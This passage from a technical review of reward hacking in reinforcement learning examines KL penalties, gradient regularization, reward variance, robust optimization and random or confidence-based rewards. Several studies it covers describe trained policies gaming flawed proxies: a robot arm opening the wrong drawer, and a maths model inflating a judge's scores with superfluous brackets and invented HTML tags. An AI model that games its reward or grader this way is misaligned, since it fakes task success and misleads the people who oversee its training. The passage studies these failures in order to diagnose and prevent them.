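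There is also little evidence that current reward models are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, and the scores looked approximately normal in most tests. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the mean reward by less than 0.03. They did not search all possible sequences, and future rewards could be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are.

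Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward can increase without limit as the penalty weakens, but only if the proxy's errors are both light-tailed and independent of true quality. They suspect that dependence between errors and quality explains the decline Gao and colleagues observed, since the responses a proxy overrates most may also be unusually bad.

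One proposed remedy is a penalty that is more sensitive to rare, large changes, such as the *Rényi divergence* of order 2, $\log\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. For the policy that uses the exploit 1% of the time, it equals 4.6, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08. In the experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, penalties of this family kept the gold reward much steadier. They limit the reward a policy can gain within a fixed divergence budget, but they do not correct the scores. With an error of 1,000 points and a coefficient of 1, a policy that used the exploit every time would still gain far more reward than the 13.8 it lost to the penalty.

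### Large divergence without exploitation

A large KL divergence can also come from real improvement. If the reference model writes a response once in a million attempts, a policy that always writes it has a divergence of 13.8 nats, whether the response is an exploit or a correct proof. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two projects that trained reasoning models successfully without an explicit KL penalty. One of them argued that a large divergence from the initial model is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. The paper describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not correct the proxy.

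Some divergence also has no effect on either reward. In the constructed chatbot run, the average score rose from 0.40 to 0.70 by update 340. If the score were pass or fail, a policy could make the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.18 by making passing responses more common and changing nothing else. The run's KL divergence reached 15, so most of the movement was unnecessary for the score. This does not show that the optimizer was faulty, since reinforcement learning normally produces much more divergence than the gain in score requires.

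### The penalty is a proxy too

No one can compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so training programs estimate it from samples. The estimate is one more stand-in, and it can go wrong even when the reward is perfect. The two most common estimators are

$$K_1=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad K_3=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-1-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

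In a constructed example with only two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, but the policy now gives the first a higher probability than the second.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Policy probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| $K_1$ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| $K_3$ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Both estimators give the correct average of 0.37. $K_1$ is negative for the second response, even though a true KL divergence is never negative. This is harmless if the program subtracts $K_1$ from the reward, because the neglected response then gets a bonus and the favoured one gets a penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

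Subtracting $K_3$ from the reward here increases the divergence that the penalty was supposed to limit, even though $K_3$ looks like the safer choice because it is never negative and varies less between samples. The penalty is 2.39 for the neglected response and only 0.14 for the favoured one, so the update makes the neglected response even rarer.

Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The reward was an exact check of the answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Subtracting $K_3$ from the reward still led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength they tried, which they attribute to the bias and variance of the resulting gradient. Subtracting $K_1$ instead, which gives an unbiased gradient, was stable and outperformed GRPO's usual method of differentiating $K_3$ inside the loss. At a coefficient of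 0.05, the average relative improvement for the 7-billion-parameter model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain.

These collapses are optimizer pathologies, because the reward was right and the update did not follow the intended objective. But they were caused by the KL penalty, which many teams add to guard against proxy exploitation. If KL divergence surged during such a run, strengthening the penalty could make the collapse worse.

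Samples from an older version of the policy can also distort the KL estimate. Suppose the samples in the example came from an earlier version that still gave both responses a probability of one half. The average of $K_1$ would then be −0.51 and the average of $K_3$ would be 1.27, while the true divergence is still 0.37. Subtracting the negative average would raise the score as the policy moved away from the reference model. A clearly negative KL average over many samples is therefore a useful warning that the samples do not come from the policy being evaluated. The collapses do not show whether policies learn to collect such false bonuses systematically.

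*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related error in GRPO, whose KL term lacks the importance weights that old samples require. Even an imperfect penalty can help when samples are old. When Shah and colleagues trained on samples from policies several updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable, while both $K_1$ in the reward and $K_3$ in the loss kept training stable. The reward was an exact check, so the penalty was helping the optimizer.

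### When success and exploitation rise together

A gold reward can also miss exploitation if it reduces behaviour to a single number. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that judges from camera images whether a robot has carried out an instruction. The researchers used the simulator's record of the drawers to classify each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure (opening the upper drawer further instead) or another kind of failure.

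| | Before training | Change with Robometer | Change with the simulator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |

In the Robometer runs, the policy learned to open the wrong drawer even though the proxy reward and the success rate both rose. The usual test therefore misses the problem, and if success is the true reward, the runs do not meet the definition of proxy exploitation. KL divergence does not reveal the error either, since these policies ended up about as far from the initial policy as policies whose rewards did not encourage it. The comparison changed only the reward and kept the task and optimizer fixed, so it identifies the reward as the cause.

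Robometer did not rank the wrong drawer above the right one in these runs. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most attempts achieved very little. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ and then rescales. For a class of outcomes $c$ with probability $p_\beta(c)$, this gives

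$$\frac{\partial\log p_\beta(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}\bigg|_{\beta\to\infty}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde r]$$

With a strong penalty, a class of outcomes becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds the overall average. Successes average 0.32 above the overall average and wrong-object failures 0.29, so both should become more common and the other failures less common.

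If every attempt received the average score of its class, a coefficient of 0.5 would raise successes to about 30% and wrong-object failures to about 23%. A coefficient of 0.1 would raise them to about 61% and 37%. A more accurate optimizer would not avoid this, because the objective also favours wrong-object failures.

In another set of runs, which started from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher than successes (0.70 against 0.63), yet both outcomes still became more common. This kind of exploitation can therefore occur with or without misranking, and misranking does not immediately reverse the gain in success. If optimization becomes strong enough and wrong-object failures have the highest scores, they displace successes and cause the familiar decline in true reward. Luo and colleagues observed this in a simpler set-up, where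 training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of robot movement.

They also used the formula to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube, with a similar cube as a decoy. The initial policy chose between cubes by position, so the relevant comparison was between stacks of the decoy and stacks of the target. The formula predicted that decoy stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Across nine studies, seven of them predicted in advance, every prediction about wrong-object failures was correct.

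The repair changed only the reward. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object the instruction did not mention to its original place in the simulator, rendered the images again and used Robometer to compute a new score. Training on this score raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. On a physical robot, the policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original reward.

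The prediction uses 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, while a single training run uses 5,040. But someone has to name the failure in advance, label the attempts and decide which outcomes compete with one another. The formula also only redistributes probability among behaviours the initial policy already has, and Luo and colleagues note that full training can create new ones.

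## Experiments that vary the optimizer and the reward separately

Luo and colleagues repaired the robot arm's reward and showed that it was a cause of the exploitation, but they did not rule out other causes. If the reward were the only cause, changing only the optimizer should not stop the exploitation.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, varied the optimizer while leaving flawed scorers in place. They penalized large gradients during training, a technique called *gradient regularization*. In one experiment, a model trained against an easily fooled judge ended at 1.9% accuracy without the penalty and 67.8% with it.

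### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Ideally, training would steer the policy away from responses that the reward model misjudges. The usual measure of such misjudgement is the *Bradley-Terry loss*. A reward model that gives two responses the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ predicts that people will prefer the first with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the response people actually preferred. To measure this for the current policy, a team would need new human comparisons throughout training. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalize something that the trainer can compute by itself:

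$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

They argue that a proxy is more likely to be accurate where the expected reward is flat. The penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters reduce the reward only slightly. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but training on random samples keeps the policy moving around the top, where a sharper peak produces larger gradients. If the expected reward is flat around a policy, the proxy cannot vary much between similar responses the policy is likely to give. The true reward presumably varies slowly between similar responses too, so when a proxy gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one of the scores is wrong.

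The last step has a simple bound. Suppose the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most $a$, but the proxy separates some similar pairs by more than $K$, which is larger than $a$. If such pairs make up a share $P$ of the pairs that the policy generates, the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(a)\big)^2\,P$$

With $a=0.5$ and $K=3$, people would prefer either response at most 62% of the time, but the reward model assigns a probability above 95% to one of them being preferred. If a tenth of the pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

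The proof assumes that the policy is a Gaussian distribution over a continuous space of actions, such as the joint angles of a robot, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes gradually. A language model instead chooses discrete tokens, and there is no obvious distance between two texts. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using closeness in meaning, but they concede that the true reward in mathematics may still jump. Two solutions can differ only in the last line, with only one of them correct. Also, although a sharp peak implies errors, a flat region can still be wrong.

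To apply the penalty, the trainer computes the gradient $g$ of the loss, shifts the parameters by a small amount $\varepsilon g$, computes a second gradient $g'$ there, and updates with $g+\gamma(g'-g)/\varepsilon$. In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the formula in the published pseudocode reduces to $g'$. Each update therefore uses the gradient of a slightly worse policy instead of the current one. The penalty changes only the path that training takes. It leaves all scores unchanged, and because it is zero wherever the gradient is zero, a policy that maximizes the proxy reward, including by exploiting it, still maximizes the penalized objective.

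### Resetting the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether flatness and accuracy go together in language models by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold reward. Every 200 updates, they replaced the reference model with a copy of the current policy, which is called a *reference reset*. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped while the proxy reward rose, then fell once the reward levelled off. Sharpness and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell along with the gradient norm. They measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to the parameters. They regard resets as an indirect form of gradient regularization.

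Resets also allow an unusually close comparison between two routes to the same target. If training reaches the best policy before every reset, the policy after $k$ periods is

$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,\tilde r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the best policy for a fixed reference model and a penalty of $\beta/k$. A penalty of 0.3 over five periods therefore has the same target as a penalty of 0.06 without resets. Runs with these two settings reached similar proxy rewards after about 1,200 updates, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. No fixed penalty the researchers tried matched it. Changing the penalty had only moved Gao and colleagues' policies along one curve of gold reward against divergence, but resets led to a better curve.

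Both runs used the same proxy, so the optimization path must have made the difference. It is less clear that flatness explains why. The researchers also weakened the penalty in stages while keeping the original reference model, which gives the same sequence of targets as resets. This helped, but less than resets did. They attribute the shortfall to resets keeping the policy close to the good region it has just found, an explanation that does not involve flatness.

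The benefit also varied between models. Resets raised the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, but the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family went from 82.5% to 82.0%. Resets need many more updates, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

Explicit gradient regularization needs no resets. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularization. At 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers repeated the entire pipeline, including reward model training, three times. Gradient regularization did best with the two weaker reward models, and resets did best with the strongest. The benefit of changing the optimizer therefore depended on the quality of the reward.

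### Four ways to train the same model

In their mathematics experiments, Ackermann and colleagues varied both factors. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In some runs, a rule compared the final answer with the answer key. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model acted as the judge, using the key to score the policy's answer and reasoning for correctness from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to add superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, which inflated the judge's scores. As this began, the gradient norm rose, a warning sign that engineers associate with instability.

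The table gives accuracy on the test problems, with standard deviations over three runs for the smaller model.

| | 0.5B, judge | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, judge | 1.5B, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

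Leaving the KL penalty aside, each model has four runs that form a two-by-two experiment. The next table shows how many percentage points each repair adds, starting from the run with the judge and no regularization.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the judge with the rule | 31.4 | 71.0 |
| Add gradient regularization | 20.3 | 65.9 |
| Sum of the two separate gains | 51.7 | 136.9 |
| Do both | 35.5 | 73.8 |

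For the larger model, the gains from changing the reward and the optimizer separately add up to almost twice the gain from changing both together. If each had caused its own part of the loss, the separate gains would add up to the joint gain.

Because of this overlap, the 73.8-point loss cannot be divided uniquely between the judge and the optimizer. If a team replaces the judge first, the judge accounts for 71.0 points and the optimizer for the remaining 2.8. If it adds gradient regularization first, the optimizer accounts for 65.9 points and the judge for 7.9. Averaging the two orders would assign about 39 points to the judge and 34 to the optimizer, but this split is a convention and does not describe what happened in any run.

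The collapse needed both a judge that overrated brackets and an update rule that reinforced their use. The damage can be modeled roughly as the size of the judge's flaw multiplied by how strongly training amplifies it. Setting either factor to zero removes all of the damage, so either repair, tested alone, can appear to have fixed the only cause.

The overlap remains when the accuracies are converted to log-odds, so the possibility that gains get harder near the accuracy limit does not explain it. In log-odds, the larger model's separate gains are 4.9 and 4.7, and its joint gain is 5.1. Chance is harder to rule out for this model because the 1.5-billion-parameter figures have no error bars. For the smaller model, the separate gains add up to 16.2 percentage points more than the joint gain, with a standard error of roughly 3.

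### What the four runs leave open

In the optimizer comparison, the runs with gradient regularization used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and the others used $3\times10^{-6}$. The researchers tried both rates with and without gradient regularization and found that the higher rate helped the runs with regularization. The comparison is therefore fair as a contest between two tuned methods, but it does not isolate the effect of the regularization penalty.

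The reward comparison is also incomplete, because the rule replaces only the judge's score for correctness, which is worth up to 2 points. Every run keeps the separate formatting checks, worth up to 3 points in total. Even with the rule, the unregularized 0.5-billion-parameter policy optimized formatting at the expense of accuracy, while the regularized one followed the format slightly less well and solved more problems. The measured accuracy of 1.9% could also partly reflect answers that the evaluation program could not find among the brackets and tags.

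The share of the failure attributed to the optimizer also depends on which fix is used. With the judge-based reward, a KL penalty raised the larger model's accuracy by 53.6 points, while gradient regularization raised it by 65.9. With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered accuracy slightly for the larger model and by 7.9 points for the smaller one.

A more basic objection is that a remedy can work without showing where the fault began. The unregularized optimizer raised the judge's score, as it was supposed to, so by definition there was no optimizer pathology. Changing the optimizer still recovered most of the lost accuracy. The judge's flaw existed before training and remained afterward, since gradient regularization did not stop the judge from overrating brackets. The experiment shows that the effects of the two causes cannot be separated, but the judge is still the only component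 that failed at its intended function. A finite run also cannot rule out that the regularized policy would have learned to exploit the brackets later.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could even cause reward hacking if the proxy has maxima that are flat but wrong, and that a low gradient norm would then be misleading. They did not observe this and know of no proxy with such maxima, but a reward model that consistently prefers long answers could plausibly have them. Small changes to a long answer leave it long, so the reward model overrates similar answers too, and there is no sharp change in reward to reveal the error. The brackets may have been an easier target for gradient regularization, because removing a few of them could change the judge's verdict.

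Both remedies are still useful. A team that grades essays or proofs may have no answer key to build a rule from, but it can still regularize the gradient. With gradient regularization, the smaller policy did as well under the 1.5-billion-parameter judge as it did without regularization under a stronger 4-billion-parameter judge, and training took 84 minutes instead of 88. A team with a reliable checker gets most of the benefit without changing the optimizer. The owners of the constructed chatbot run could retrain from update 300 with each repair separately, but they would need a third run with both to find out how much the effects overlap.

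Sometimes it is unclear which failure regularization has fixed. Ackermann and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a harder collection, with an exact check of answers and a formatting bonus. Between updates 250 and 1,000, the unregularized model improved from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth of the questions but got worse on the other four fifths, while the regularized model improved on all five. The researchers describe the unregularized run as hacking a rule by concentrating on easy questions. But the rule graded every answer correctly, and accuracy fell in most groups, so another engineer could just as reasonably call it overtraining.

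### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

The reward also affects how quickly the optimizer makes progress. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still make learning extremely slow if its *reward variance* is low, meaning that its scores differ little across the responses the policy is likely to give.

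Take a policy that chooses between two responses with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let the first earn $\Delta$ more reward. Under the softmax gradient flow used earlier,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=2\,p_1p_2\,\Delta$$

If $\Delta$ shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the ranking is still correct, but the same improvement takes 100 times as long. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy. It holds because low variance makes the gradient small and prevents it from growing quickly.

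For best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO. They used one large reward model as the gold reward and trained several proxies on its rankings. They also made a compressed copy of the gold reward, which preserved every ranking but narrowed the gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing their variance. Accuracy in the table is the share of pairs of the policy's own responses that each reward ranks in the same order as the gold reward.

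| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on responses from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy even improved the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Across the rewards, the increase in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation may not hold generally, because the comparison covers only a handful of rewards and one of them was built to be accurate but slow. The proxies' advantage was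 temporary, since with longer training the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could decline through reward hacking.

The slow run is caused by a property of the reward, but it resembles an optimizer pathology because training barely raises the score it was set to raise. An engineer who saw only the logs would probably suspect that the learning rate was too low. Changing either the reward or the optimizer could again fix the problem. In the two-response example, one could widen the gap between the scores or switch from RLOO to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so gives the two responses the same advantages at any gap. But GRPO would also magnify meaningless differences, as it did with the small length bonus.

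Low variance in reward depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a reward model gives a high score only to one excellent response, a policy that sometimes writes that response can learn from it, but a policy that almost never writes it gets almost no signal. When Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several policies, the reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward differed from one policy to another. The least accurate of the four on a standard benchmark produced the highest variance and the largest gain in proxy reward with every policy, but not the largest gain in gold reward.

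These results make the gradient norm harder to use as a diagnostic. In the summarization runs, a falling norm accompanied a more accurate reward model. When the reward is compressed, a small norm means the policy is learning almost nothing. To tell these cases apart, an engineer would have to look at when the norm is low and whether the reward has already risen.

### Doubt about the reward, rewritten as a penalty

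Some methods address flaws in the reward by changing the policy's objective. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over the behaviour of a reference policy. Many possible true rewards satisfy this condition, and the method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one.

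For a task with a single response, the result follows from splitting the true reward into two parts. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Every candidate for the true reward then has the form

$$R=r\,\tilde r+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;U$$

where $U$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let $g$ be the policy's average proxy reward, and let $\chi^2=\sum_y(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ measure how far it has moved. In the worst case, $U$ is lowest wherever the policy has moved for reasons unrelated to the proxy. The average true reward is then

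$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

A gain of $g$ requires $\chi^2$ of at least $g^2$, so the second term penalizes only the part of $\chi^2$ above $g^2$. With $r=0.4$, the value Liu, Sun and Zheng chose for their chatbot experiment, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward has a positive worst-case gain only if $\chi^2$ is below about 1.19. At $\chi^2=10$, the worst case is a loss of 2.35 standard deviations.

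An assumption about the reward has thus become a charge on the policy's movement. The familiar KL penalty has a similar double reading, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show. Maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to maximizing reward against an imagined opponent who may alter the scores within limits. For a given policy, the opponent's worst choice is to replace each reward with

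$$\tilde r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In the invented question with two correct answers and $\beta=0.1$, this changes the reward under the best policy from 1 to 0.77 for A and B, and from 0 to 0.77 for a wrong answer. Because all answers then earn the same reward, shifting probability between them doesn't raise the expected reward. As with MARA, an engineer could describe the same training run as a change to the reward or a change to the optimizer.

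Replacing the judge with a rule adds information about which answers are correct, while gradient regularization, KL penalties and robust optimization use the existing information more cautiously. That may be why, after gradient regularization, the rule still added 7.9 points for the larger GSM8K model and 15.2 for the smaller one.

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their method on simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and tomato watering, and on a chatbot whose proxy reward came from a 70-million-parameter model. The method had the best worst-case reward, which is unsurprising because it optimizes for that, and it remained competitive on the true reward. The guarantee also depends on $r$, which nobody can measure without the true reward. The researchers tried several values of $r$ and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

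One comparison by Liu, Sun and Zheng keeps the reward and the written objective fixed and varies how thoroughly a network used to estimate the penalty is trained. An earlier method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), also penalizes $\chi^2$ and estimates it with a small network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. The original program trained this network too little, so the network underestimated how unusual some behaviour was, and the policy kept visiting situations that the reference policy never entered. When the researchers trained the network more thoroughly, those visits became much rarer and worst-case performance improved. Part of what looked like exploitation of the proxy had come from a poor estimate of the penalty. But in the pandemic and glucose simulations, the network detected no such visits under any method, and the researchers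 suspect that it may have missed them.

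## Experiments with random rewards and with the model's own confidence as reward

Researchers have also trained models on random rewards, which, unlike the rewards discussed so far, carry no information about the quality of a response. A policy can't earn a higher average score from these rewards, so it has nothing to exploit, and whatever it systematically learns must come from the update rule and the starting model. A model rewarded for its own confidence does have something to exploit, because a collapsed policy gets the highest score.

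### Learning from random scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The first version of the paper also gives results for several other weak or wrong rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
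|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's samples | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

The order of the last few rows may not mean much. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects blog post by one of the paper's co-authors, gave earlier figures of 15.8 points for random rewards and 19.8 for format rewards.

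These results do not fit the usual comparison of proxy and true reward. With random rewards, the average score stays the same whatever the policy does, yet accuracy rises. When incorrect answers are rewarded, a policy that maximized its reward would get every training problem wrong, so the large gain on the test suggests that training ended far from that policy, to the designers' benefit.

The gains depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers, reports that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

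Shao and colleagues suggest that training amplified a habit the Qwen model already had. Before training with spurious rewards, the model wrote 65% of its solutions partly as code, although it could not run the code. Afterward, it did so over 90% of the time, and solutions in this style were more often correct. But this shift can't easily account for the whole 21.4-point gain in accuracy, so other habits probably changed too. Even if the share had reached 100%, only 35% of the answers would have changed style, and their accuracy would have had to rise by 61 percentage points to produce that gain.

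### How clipping could turn noise into a preference

When rewards are random, each response is equally likely to have a positive or a negative advantage, so the updates to any token's probability should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability is outside the clipping limits, clipping blocks updates that would move it further out but still allows updates that would move it back. Clipping has no effect until the second update from a batch.

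In a constructed example, the policy chooses between a common token and a rare one, and the clipping limit is 0.2. The first update either triples the odds of the common token or divides them by three, with equal probability. Real updates are much smaller.

| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Lower limit (0.8 times the old value) | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Upper limit (1.2 times the old value) | 1.02 | 0.18 |
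| If the first update favours the common token | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| If the first update favours the rare token | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The common token's upper limit is above 1, so its probability can never reach it. If that probability has risen to 0.94, the second update can still push it up or down, and those pushes cancel. The rare token's probability is now below its lower limit, so clipping blocks pushes that would lower its probability further but allows pushes that would raise it. With advantages of 1 and −1, the average pull on the log-odds is 0.026 towards the rare token.

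If the common token has instead fallen to 0.65, both tokens are outside their limits. Clipping blocks every push that would move them further, so all the remaining pushes favour the common token. The average pull is 0.226, partly because the gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is larger at 0.65 than at 0.94. Averaging the two cases gives a pull of 0.10 towards the common token, although the rewards contain no information. Without clipping, the average pull is zero.

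### Doubts about clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) accept that clipping has a bias but dispute that this bias explains the gains. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the surrogate was typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that the correction was too small to teach the model anything.

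This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the larger term under random rewards is noise that averages to zero, while a bias can accumulate. If the correction always pointed in the same direction, its sum would exceed the noise's after about 300 independent responses, even with noise 17 times larger on each one, and one batch in the experiments contained about 2,000 responses.

Their experiments are more convincing. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved with clipping switched off, which should not happen if clipping caused the gains, and it sometimes fell with clipping on. Entropy rose in the unclipped runs and fell in the clipped ones, so accuracy could improve without the policy narrowing. Chen and colleagues also derive why entropy can rise under random updates. In a policy with two options, it rises on average if one option has a probability above 0.824. In the constructed case, the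 first update raises average entropy from 0.423 to 0.430.

In one run without clipping, Chen and colleagues used random rewards to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. A policy cannot exploit a random reward, so this crash was an optimizer pathology.

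Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less harm. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, a perfect checker gives the correct ones a total reward, relative to the group average, of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

They show that random rewards, on average, cancel all of the signal a perfect checker would supply. In a group of 16 responses, that signal totals 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct, and random rewards reduce it to an average of zero in both cases. The variance of the reduction also shrinks as the number of correct responses, $n_c$, approaches the group size, $G$. This may explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why their accuracy rises.

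### Had the model seen the test?

A competing explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training with random rewards may therefore have helped the Qwen model recall memorized answers.

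Chen and colleagues reply that R1-Distill-Llama-8B also improved, while a smaller Qwen-Math model that may have been contaminated did not improve as much. This shows that contamination is not enough to produce the gains, but not that they can occur without it, because Chen and colleagues describe both the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B as contaminated on MATH-500. They did find early gains for two strong models trained on older AIME problems, but little improvement for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems.

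Clipping and contamination are compatible explanations. Clipping could explain how random rewards strengthen existing behaviors, and contamination could explain why one of those behaviors is giving the right answer to MATH-500 problems. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### When certainty is the score

Some developers reward a model for its own certainty because they have no answer key. They hope that a model is usually more confident when it is right. A simple version gives each response its log-probability as a reward, and the average reward is then the negative of the policy's entropy:

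$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y)]=-H(\pi),\qquad \nabla\big(-H(\pi)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The second formula is the ordinary policy gradient with $\log\pi(y)$ as the reward. Differentiating the reward itself adds a term that averages to zero. So if the trainer treats the scores as fixed numbers and makes one plain update per batch, it performs exact gradient ascent on negative entropy. Negative entropy reaches its maximum of zero when the policy always gives the same response to a given prompt, whether or not that response is correct.

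Rewarding a model for its own confidence makes entropy collapse the goal of training. The collapse then shows that the optimization is working, although engineers usually regard it as a fault. If accuracy also falls, the collapse is proxy exploitation, so that term and "optimizer pathology" refer to the same event.

The same process can help at first. For two possible answers, the softmax gradient flow used earlier gives

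$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=2\,p_1p_2\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

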